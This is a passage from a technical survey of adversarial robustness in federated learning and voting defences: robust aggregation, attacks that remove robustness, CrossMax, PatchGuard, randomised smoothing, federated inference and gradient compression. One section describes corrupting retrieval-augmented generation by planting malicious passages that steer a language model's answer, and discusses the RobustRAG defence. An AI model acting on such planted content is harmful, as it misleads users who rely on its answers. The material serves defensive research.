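Robust aggregation rules reject outliers, so an attacker can try to avoid sending any. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes attacks in which the malicious clients keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones but shift them all in the same direction. Each round moves the model only slightly the wrong way, but the errors add up. On CIFAR-10, corrupting 20% of the clients reduced accuracy by 50%.

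The median shows why a large minority can do this. If 24 of 51 clients send values below those of all 27 honest clients, the median is the second-lowest honest value. It lies within the honest range, as the theory guarantees, but almost at its edge. The same can happen for every parameter in every round.

Zizzo and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on federated adversarial training with trimmed mean and Bulyan. Their trimmed mean keeps the n − 2f values closest to the median, which can differ slightly from cutting both ends equally. Of the 51 clients, 24 were malicious for trimmed mean and Krum and 12 for Bulyan, the most each rule was designed to resist.

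The attack on Krum was different. Krum picks one client's update and uses it whole, so a malicious client that gets picked controls the next version of the model. The malicious clients used this control to introduce gradient masking, which made the model look robust under PGD when it was not.

| Test set and rule | Bad clients | Robust accuracy, no bad clients | Robust accuracy, with bad clients | Clean accuracy, with bad clients |
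|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82% | 46.20% | 93.98% |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 92.71% | 79.01% | 96.57% |
| MNIST, Krum | 24 | 81.82% | 0.29% (apparent 81.99%) | 88.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 69.07% | 50.54% | 70.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 69.97% | 60.09% | 78.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 24 | 70.02% | 4.19% (apparent 67.41%) | 77.33% |

The Krum result is the most worrying, because a defender who ran only a standard PGD test would have measured 81.99% accuracy on MNIST and seen no problem. An attack that rescaled the model's scores, much like the one that defeats defensive distillation, showed that the true figure was 0.29%. Attacks computed on another model and transferred to this one left accuracy at 12.64%. The masking attack failed against trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combine values from several clients, so no single client has such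 fine control.

On MNIST, the attack on trimmed mean halved robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy by only 5 points. Adversarial robustness seems easier to destroy than clean accuracy, so a server that monitors only clean accuracy may miss most of the damage.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. But Bulyan faced half as many attackers as trimmed mean did, so their experiment doesn't show that it is better against the same number. The figures for both rules are also the highest reached during training. On MNIST, robust accuracy with trimmed mean dropped soon after its peak of 46.20%.

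The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covers two easy datasets, because the researchers lacked the computing power to test the aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, and it predates AutoAttack's use as a standard test. Its figures don't predict how a current system would perform, but they show that a rule can stay within its stated limits and still lose much of the model's robustness.

### Clients that remove robustness on purpose

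Kim and colleagues studied malicious clients whose only aim is to make the shared model easier to evade. These clients try to replace the adversarially trained model with one that classifies unaltered inputs well but has no robustness. Anyone can then attack the finished model with ordinary PGD, without the trigger that a normal backdoor needs.

With plain averaging, a single client among 40 could cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.7% to 0.4% in one round, while clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Because the attack reverses the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, it would look like an improvement to anyone watching only clean accuracy.

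The one-round attack requires a very large update, which robust aggregation handles well. Trimmed mean kept robust accuracy at 42.3% and the median kept it at 41.6%. Kim and colleagues then had several clients make smaller changes over many rounds. This works because robustness declines gradually as the parameters move from the robust model towards an ordinary one, so the attackers never need a large update.

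The slower attack defeated trimmed mean but not the median. The median largely held until attackers outnumbered honest clients, although robustness fell slightly before then.

Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the two rules. Robust and ordinary models gave very similar outputs in most layers, so the hybrid uses the median in the five of 21 layers that matter most and trimmed mean in the others. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of attack was:

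| Attackers among 40 clients | Values trimmed from each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

The hybrid did better in every case but never kept much more than half of the original 42.7%. The attackers also moved the model more gradually in the two cases with higher accuracy, so the heavier trimming may not be the only reason accuracy was higher.

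In all four cases there were more attackers than values trimmed from each end, which breaks the condition f ≤ βn that the theory behind trimmed mean assumes. The results therefore show what happens when a defender underestimates the number of attackers, but they don't refute the theory. A real server usually has no way of knowing that number.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require guessing how many clients are malicious. The server computes each client model's loss on trusted data it holds, sorts the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the models from the low-loss group. The method is meant to work even if most clients are malicious, and it beat the median, trimmed mean and Krum in tests with flipped labels, reversed updates and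 added noise.

The same filter would probably fail against clients that remove robustness, because their models do well on unaltered data and could have a lower loss than honest clients' models. The server could measure the loss on attacked data instead, but then a client could use gradient masking to pass the test, as in the attack on Krum. To detect this, the server would need attacks that account for masking, and would have to run them on every client's model in every round.

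### Attackers inside the federation

A client that sends only honest updates can still use its white-box copy of the model to attack other clients. For example, a spammer who helps train a shared spam filter can test messages on their own copy until one gets through. No aggregation rule can detect this, because everything the spammer sends to the server is honest.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* measured how much this access is worth, using 40 clients. The external attacker in the table had to work from a separately trained substitute model. The figures are for CIFAR-10:

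| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Federated, adversarial | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Each client alone, adversarial | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Personalised, adversarial (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Adversarial training almost removed the threat from outsiders, but insiders' attacks still often succeeded because every client had exactly the same model. The 77% figure probably overstates the protection, because the substitute appears to have been an ordinary model, and attacks computed on one may transfer poorly to an adversarially trained model.

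The proposed remedy, pFedDef, gives clients different models. The clients jointly train three component models with adversarial examples, and each client combines the three using weights suited to its own data. An attack computed on one client's mixture is less effective against another's. Accuracy under internal attack rose from 30% to 48%, but clean accuracy fell by 14 points.

An insider still has all three component models and lacks only the weights the victim uses to combine them. In tests, pFedDef held up against attacks that combined several clients' models. A stronger attack aimed at every plausible mixture at once might do better, so part of the gain may depend on the attacks being too weak.

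It is also hard to combine pFedDef with robust aggregation. The server must merge updates for three models instead of one, and the researchers say that existing rules don't necessarily fit this arrangement. Without a suitable rule, a single client could ruin the training by sending very large updates. A defender may therefore have to choose between better protection against insiders who attack the finished model and against those who attack the training.

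### What robust aggregation costs

Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates. There are 1,275 pairs with 51 clients and 499,500 with 1,000, so about 20 times as many clients means almost 400 times as much computation. For a model with 10 million parameters, comparing 1,000 updates takes about 5 trillion multiplications per round. One modern graphics processor can do this in seconds, so the amount of computation matters mainly for very large models. The median and trimmed mean need much less computation because they only sort or search one value per client for each parameter.

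The loss of privacy may matter more. The server needs access to each client's separate values to compare them, which conflicts with schemes that reveal only the sum of all updates. Kim and colleagues prefer trimmed mean to the median partly because they consider it more private, and they designed their hybrid for the same reason. This distinction is doubtful, since the server also has to compare clients' values to trim the extreme ones.

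Robust aggregation also discards updates from honest clients. Krum uses only one update per round, which lowered robust accuracy on MNIST by about 9 points even with no attackers. Multi-Krum discards fewer updates because it averages several of those with the lowest scores.

A robust rule may discard information that only one client has. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 for some parameter, and a tenth, the only one that treats a certain rare disease, sends 5. Plain averaging gives 0.5, so the model starts to learn about the disease. The median and trimmed mean both give 0. González and colleagues note that when clients' data differ greatly, robust rules can treat honest updates as outliers, and training converges less well.

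A better rule can't solve this completely, because a malicious client can imitate an honest one with unusual data. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that the remaining error, measured as the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss, is at least of the order of

(f/n) · G²

where G² limits how far the honest clients' gradients can lie from their average, as a mean squared distance. If a quarter of the clients are bad, doubling the typical distance between honest gradients makes this unavoidable error four times as large.

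### Mixing updates before combining them

Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself.

In the example with five clients, the four values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the four honest values, so mixing replaces each of them with their average, 1.075. It replaces the malicious value with the average of −20, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which is −4.25. The median, trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.075, whereas without mixing they returned 1.0.

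The researchers tested mixing on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives clean accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Bucketing, an earlier remedy, averages the updates in small random groups before aggregating them. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
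|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |

Krum alone did no better than guessing. Mixing improved every rule, but the best result was still 19 points below the 98.03% that plain averaging reached without attackers. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a defender might not be able to identify that point.

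The experiments are better evidence for mixing than the theory is. Allouah and colleagues rate a rule by a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates, so a smaller κ is better. They prove that mixing changes κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

If κ is 6 and 10 of 1,000 clients are bad, mixing lowers the limit to about 0.6. With four bad clients among 17, as in the experiment, the formula gives about 17, which is worse than the original 6. The formula gives a limit below the original κ only if fewer than one client in nine is bad, so the large gains in the experiment must have another explanation.

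Mixing requires pairwise comparisons like Krum's, so it removes the median's speed advantage. It doesn't help the lone hospital either. With f = 1, the other nine hospitals are each other's nearest neighbours, so their values and the median stay at 0. Allouah and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so it remains uncertain whether mixing would protect adversarial training equally well.

### Adversarial training on weak devices

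Adversarial training is computationally demanding for a phone or a sensor. By the earlier count for PGD, ten attack steps on half of each batch take about 4.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the 40 steps that Zizzo and colleagues used for MNIST take about 14 times as much. Some clients may therefore skip the adversarial examples or make only a few.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* suggests that clients with spare computing power should make extra adversarial examples for weaker clients with similar data. This raised robustness most when the clients had little computing power overall.

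Robust aggregation can undermine federated adversarial training. Kim and colleagues compared a federation in which all 40 clients used adversarial examples with one in which only 15 could, keeping the total number of examples about the same. With only 15, robustness was 14% lower under trimmed mean and 20% lower under the median. This is probably because the 15 clients were a minority whose updates differed from the rest, so the aggregation rules partly filtered out the updates that made the model robust.

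## Can aggregating predictions stop evasion?

A system can also combine predictions instead of model updates. It can run several models on an input, or one model on several versions or parts of the input, and combine their predictions using a rule such as a majority vote. This resists evasion only if an attacker who alters the input can change just a minority of the votes.

An ordinary ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models, fails this condition. Every member receives the whole altered picture, and adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker with access to the models can also run PGD on the averaged output to attack every member at once. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained ten image classifiers in the ordinary way and attacked the group with an L∞ budget of 6/255. Their voting rule classified 17 times as many attacked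 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly as plain averaging did. Plain averaging must therefore have scored below 6%, since no rule can score more than 100%.

### CrossMax: a different way to count the same votes

The rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose, CrossMax, addresses a weakness of averaging, which is that one very confident member can outweigh the rest. Suppose one model gives a picture a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another gives it 2 and 1. An attacker has fooled a third model into giving 0 and 20. The average is 1.7 for "cat" and 7.3 for "dog", so "dog" wins. CrossMax works as follows:

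1. Subtract each model's highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any model now gives it.
3. Take the median score for each class, or for some ensembles the k-th highest, and choose the class with the highest result.

In the example, the scores become (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). Step 2 changes nothing, because both classes already have a highest score of 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

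The full defence applies this rule to the layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly respond as they would to a dog. They fitted a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' predictions. The network also receives four resolutions of each picture together, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would beat the current leaders on RobustBench.

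But all the layers process the same altered picture, so nothing limits an attacker to a minority of them. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its published code and attacked it with methods designed for it. CrossMax was masking the gradient, so they replaced it with a plain average, computed the attack on that version, and tried the altered pictures on the real model. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, from PGD onwards:

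| Attack, L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, extra steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used 100 pictures per dataset, so each figure could be wrong by several points, but the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be due to chance. The fall also makes CrossMax's 17-fold advantage over averaging doubtful, because that comparison used gradient attacks on the same rule. Zhang and colleagues could not test the 78% and 51% claims because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the adversarially trained models.

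One argument for the defence was that attacks on it produce recognisable images, as attacks on robust models often do. An attack aimed at "cat", for instance, produces something like a cat. The re-evaluation found that a model can have this property and still have very little robustness.

Fort found that the first version of the attackers' report also had a bug, which allowed changes up to ten times the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures to disk and checking them against the original defence with a separate program.

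### Votes from small parts of a picture

Voting works much better against an adversarial patch. The attacker can change the pixels in one small region however they like, as with a sticker on a road sign, but can't change the rest of the picture. If each vote depends on only a small part of the picture, the attacker can't affect most of the votes.

Suppose a patch can affect at most k votes. In the worst case, it takes k votes from the correct class, which had A, and gives them all to the runner-up, which had B. The correct class still wins if

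A − k > B + k, or A − B > 2k

If a patch can affect at most 15 of 100 votes, it cannot overturn a lead of more than 30. A result of 66 to 34 becomes 51 to 49 at worst, while 65 to 35 could become a tie. A lead of more than 30 on the unaltered picture is therefore a certificate that no such patch can change the prediction, whatever it contains.

Ordinary networks don't limit k in this way. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) examined ResNet-50, which combines evidence from many image positions. The evidence at each position can depend on an area 483 pixels wide, which is wider than a typical 224-pixel input. Patches covering 3% of the pixels raised the error rate on ImageNet to 99.9%. They made only another 24.5% of the local predictions wrong, but the scores they produced for the wrong class were high enough to dominate the average.

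PatchGuard uses a network whose local predictions each depend on a small area, such as BagNet-17, where the area is 17 pixels wide. A patch p pixels wide then affects a square of local predictions whose width is at most

w = (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

Here r is the width of the area each prediction is based on, and s is the distance between neighbouring areas. For example, a 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel picture. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 6, so the patch can affect at most 36 of the picture's 676 local predictions. A lead of more than 72 votes would be safe.

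Counting votes throws away how strong each piece of evidence is, so PatchGuard adds up the evidence and guards against extreme values by masking:

1. For each class, set any negative evidence to zero.
2. Find the w-by-w window with the most evidence for that class, and remove it.
3. Add up the remaining evidence, and choose the class with the highest total.

If an attacker puts a huge amount of evidence for a wrong class in one window, PatchGuard removes that window. If the attacker adds little enough that PatchGuard removes an unaltered window instead, the patch has added no more evidence than PatchGuard removed. In both cases, the wrong class ends up with no more evidence than it originally had outside the patch.

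Suppose there are five positions and each window covers one. The correct class has evidence 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a wrong class has 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Whatever the attacker does at one position, the wrong class ends with at most 5. The correct class can lose both the attacked position and the strongest remaining one, which still leaves at least 10, so the prediction is certified.

Xiang and colleagues compared PatchGuard with De-randomized Smoothing, an earlier defence that classifies narrow bands of the picture separately and takes a majority vote. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, the share of pictures with a correct prediction that no patch of the stated size can change:

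| Defence | ImageNette, 2% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over bands | 92.1%, 79.1% | 44.4%, 14.0% | 83.9%, 56.2% |
| PatchGuard over bands | 92.1%, 79.9% | 43.6%, 15.7% | 84.6%, 57.7% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 95.0%, 86.7% | 54.6%, 26.0% | 83.9%, 47.3% |

On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, masking raised certified accuracy by less than two points over a plain vote on the same bands, so most of the protection comes from limiting how much of the image each vote uses. The choice of local network mattered more than masking, and neither network was best on every dataset.

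The restriction greatly lowers clean accuracy on hard tasks. PatchGuard's best clean accuracy on ImageNet here is 54.6%, compared with about 76.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The certificate also covers only a single patch no larger than the defender assumed. An L∞ attack changes every pixel slightly and so reaches all 676 local predictions. But BagNet computes all its local predictions in one pass, so the defence needs far less computation than classifying each small piece of the image separately.

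### Votes from separate documents

The same idea applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. An attacker may be able to plant a false or malicious passage among the retrieved passages. If the model reads them all together, one planted passage can affect the whole answer, much as a patch affects every prediction in ResNet-50.

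*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. With ten passages in ten groups, two planted passages can change at most two answers. By the rule for patches, a lead of more than four votes is safe, so an answer that leads eight votes to two would still win, but a lead of seven to three could become a tie.

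Free text is harder to count than labels. When a model is asked for the highest mountain, its outputs might include "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", which all mean the same thing. A simple count would treat these as three answers, so a repeated false answer could win. RobustRAG therefore has two methods for combining text.

Isolating the passages probably lowers accuracy on questions that need facts from several of them. If one passage names a book's author and another gives the author's birthplace, the model needs both to say where the book's author was born. Larger groups would help, but each planted passage would then spoil a larger share of the answers. The model also has to run once per group instead of once per question. An attacker who can plant enough passages to control most of the groups can still control the final answer.

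### Votes from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate against small changes to the whole picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f, classify many copies of the input with different random noise, and choose the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest

The noise added to each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An attacker can only shift all the noisy copies by the same small amount. If that shift is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies look much like copies the defender might have drawn anyway, so the vote shares can't change much.

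Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction stays the same for any change whose L2 size is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has a probability of 0.9 and one other class has the remaining 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the top class still had 0.9 but the runner-up had only 0.05, R would be about 0.73.

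The proof uses the classifier that would help the attacker most while still giving the correct class 90% of the votes. With two classes, this classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attack, 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the picture. A shift of 0.5 would leave the correct class with 61% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 would produce a tie. Every other classifier with the same 90% would give the correct class at least as many votes after a shift of the same size, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

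Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, then assumed that a single runner-up class had all the remaining probability. The chance of issuing a wrong certificate was at most 0.1%. Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time.

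The defender needs the large sample to establish that p_A is very close to 1. If all copies in a sample of 100 agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If all copies in a sample of 100,000 agree, the limit is about 1.9.

These were the results on ImageNet in 2019, with the best noise level for each radius:

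| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes pictures harder to recognise, even for the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy pictures. A network that classified noisy pictures more accurately would raise these scores without any change to the proof.

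An L2 certificate guarantees little against attacks within the L∞ budgets that most benchmarks use. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.0013 each, about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual ImageNet budget is four steps. On CIFAR-10, whose images have fewer values, the radius of 0.64 from the example corresponds to about three steps.

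For everyday predictions, a defender can use fewer copies and skip the certificate. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. But the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close to be sure of the winner. With 10,000 copies, it declined only 1% of the time. An attacker can make the system decline often, even within the certified radius, by moving a picture to a point where two classes nearly tie.

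Voting moves much of the computation needed for robustness from training to prediction. By the earlier count, ten-step adversarial training with TRADES adds about 24 forward passes per training picture, or 12 billion for a run on 500 million samples. Classifying 100 copies of each picture instead of one adds 99 forward passes per prediction, so voting adds as many passes as that training run after about 120 million predictions. Certifying every prediction would add as many after about 120,000.

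### When some of the voters are malicious

In federated inference, clients keep their own trained models and a server combines their predictions. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls up to f of the n clients, always fewer than half, and can make them return any probabilities. The server doesn't know which clients the attacker controls, and they can change from one query to the next.

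This attacker changes the votes rather than the image. But the votes are the server's input, so the number of corrupted clients is the perturbation budget.

An obvious defence is to replace the average with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or median. But a rule can come very close to the honest average and still choose the wrong class. Suppose three honest clients return these probabilities for three classes:

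- (1, 0, 0)
- (0, 1, 0)
- (0.50, 0.47, 0.03)

Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first class wins. An estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is only 0.014 away, but it makes the second class win. A guarantee that the estimate is close to the average therefore doesn't ensure the same class wins when the top two are nearly tied.

Dhasade and colleagues prove that two further quantities matter. The margin is the gap between the two highest average probabilities. The disagreement, σₓ, is the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities for a class, taken for the class where it is largest. The trimmed mean is certain to choose the same class as the honest average if

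margin > 2 · (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σₓ

where κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With one corrupted client among 17, the margin must be more than about 1.8 times the disagreement. With four, it must be more than 5.6 times. A disagreement of 0.1 would then require a margin of 0.56, and above about 0.18 the theorem can guarantee nothing, because the margin can't exceed 1. Even where the guarantee holds, it says only that corruption won't change the answer. The honest average may itself be wrong.

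The researchers also trained a small network, called DeepSet-TM, to combine the clients' predictions. It applies the same function to each client's probabilities, averages the results, and applies a second function to the average to choose a class. The order of the clients doesn't matter, so with four corrupted clients among 17, there are 2,380 possible groups to consider instead of 57,120 ordered selections.

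Training uses 300 random choices of corrupted clients at a time and alters their votes with 50 gradient steps, as in ordinary adversarial training. A trimmed mean replaces the average inside the network when the system is in use, but not during training, to save computation. Even so, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 86 minutes instead of one. The defence leaves the clients' own models unchanged.

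The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks, with uneven data and 17 clients, four of them corrupted. AG-News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

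DeepSet-TM beat the next-best rule by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.2 on AG-News, with its lead on CIFAR-10 in between. Without the four corrupted clients, it scored 70.5%, 79.6% and 86.2%, so they still lowered its scores considerably.

The size of the gain depends heavily on one attack, PGD. It was the most damaging attack on every other rule, and DeepSet-TM had trained against that kind of attack. Dhasade and colleagues exclude PGD from one of their own comparisons for this reason. Excluding it here shrinks DeepSet-TM's lead over the best other rule to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News.

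PGD also seems not to have found the worst votes against DeepSet-TM. On AG-News, it left accuracy at 83.2%, but a much simpler attack, in which every corrupted client votes for the class least similar to the leading one, cut it to 77.5%. PGD can choose any votes, including those, so it should do at least as much damage. Tripling its steps made no real difference. The gradients are probably misleading, as when Square Attack beats a gradient attack on RobustBench, and a better attack might lower the scores further.

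None of this protects the honest clients from an altered picture, since the server sends every client the same one. If the picture fools most of them, the wrong class can win without any corrupted votes. Corrupted clients make this evasion easier. In a simple majority vote among 17 clients, an attacker needs nine votes, so one who controls four clients has to fool only five of the other 13.

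## What does gradient compression add?

Gradient compression shortens the updates that clients send during training. It gives no direct protection against evasion, because it doesn't act on the input the attacker alters. It can limit how much malicious clients can affect training, and it can make private data harder to reconstruct. But it makes robust aggregation less effective, and in one large test it lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models.

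### How to shorten an update

Top-k sparsification sends only the k gradient entries with the largest absolute values, together with their positions. Quantisation sends every entry but uses fewer bits for each. Many quantisers round at random so that the result is right on average. If only 0 and 1 are available, for example, 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Sign compression keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative.

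For an update with one million 32-bit values, the savings are:

| Method | What the client sends | Total bits | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 values of 32 bits | 32,000,000 | 1 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 1,000,000 values of 8 bits | 8,000,000 | 1/4 |
| Signs | 1,000,000 signs of 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 1/32 |
| Top 1% | 10,000 values of 32 bits, each with a 20-bit position | 520,000 | about 1/62 |

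A position takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than one million.

Discarding 99% of every update could leave some parameters untrained. Error feedback prevents this by adding whatever the client didn't send to its next update. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (1.0, 0.4) in every round, and the client may send only one entry:

| Round | Gradient plus remainder | Sent | Kept for later |
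|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.4) | 1.0 for the first parameter | (0, 0.4) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.8) | 1.0 for the first parameter | (0, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1.0, 1.2) | 1.2 for the second parameter | (1.0, 0) |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.4) | 2.0 for the first parameter | (0, 0.4) |

Without error feedback, the second parameter would never change. Earlier studies cited in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) used such techniques to compress gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy.

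### Gradient masking and model compression

FGSM and PGD can still follow the finished model's gradient, so gradient compression is not a form of gradient masking.

Compressing the finished model is a separate technique. In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (2022), Usynin, Klause and colleagues converted the weights and activations of trained image classifiers from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. This made the models about three-quarters smaller and changed clean accuracy by no more than 1%. The conversion had no significant effect on robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but it improved robustness against attacks transferred from a similar model by up to 5% for smaller networks and 20% for larger ones. This gain is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knew about the conversion could probably compute the attack on a substitute model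 converted the same way.

### Majority votes on signs

Sign compression limits each client's influence because no client can send a large value. In signSGD with majority vote, clients send only signs, and the server moves each parameter by a fixed step in the direction most clients vote for. In the earlier example with five clients, the malicious client's −20 becomes one vote against four, just as −0.1 would.

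In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven machines, up to three of which reversed every sign they sent. The network still learned, but with three attackers the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable. Without attackers, the method cut training time by about 25% on 7 to 15 machines and gave slightly lower test accuracy.

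The proof covers any minority of attackers, provided they are "blind", meaning they must decide how to distort their gradients before seeing them. They can reverse a gradient, rescale it or randomise its signs. The proof doesn't cover clients that study the honest updates and coordinate their own, as the attackers in *A Little Is Enough* do.

In *BROADCAST*, Zhu and Ling (2021) tested sign voting on a simple linear classifier with 50 honest clients and 20 malicious ones. Sign voting almost failed under all three attacks and did not converge even without one. The test was harsh because each client in their method computes its gradient from a single example, which makes the signs very noisy.

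Voting also discards the size of the value each client sends. If nine clients send −1 and one sends 50, the average is 4.1, but the vote is nine to one for a negative value. Bernstein and colleagues use the same proportions to show why their proof needs gradient noise that is symmetric around a single peak. Like the median, sign voting can discard the contribution of an honest client whose data are unusual.

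### Sparse updates against poisoning

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, use top-k sparsification to limit poisoning. Each round has three main steps:

1. Each client scales its update down if the L2 length is above a limit, which is called clipping.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the remainder from earlier rounds.
3. The server changes only the k parameters with the largest totals and keeps the rest of the totals for later.

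The method relies on malicious clients needing to change different parameters from the honest majority. Clipping stops malicious clients from forcing those parameters into the top k with huge values. Without clipping, the attackers made the model assign their chosen wrong label to every example they targeted. The remainder also stores malicious contributions, so a patient attacker might still get some of them through.

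The main test simulated 100,000 devices, 2% of them malicious, with 100 taking part in each round. The attackers tried to plant wrong labels for 500 particular pictures. The table gives their success rates, and every defence in it includes clipping:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% |
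| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% |

Panda and colleagues claim that SparseFed lowers test accuracy by no more than 1%, but they report larger losses. Without attackers, accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 87.0% with k = 50,000 and 79.8% with k = 1,000. (The 1% may refer to clipping alone, which scored 88.0%.) They say they used k = 1,000 for the three datasets in the table, so the strong protection probably lowered accuracy by about ten points.

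The basic version of SparseFed doesn't reduce uploads either, because the server sparsifies the updates after clients have sent them in full. A variant built on an existing compression method, FetchSGD, also shortens the uploads. The attacks in these tests planted specific errors or wrecked the training, so the results don't show whether SparseFed would stop clients from removing adversarial robustness.

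### Reconstructing private data

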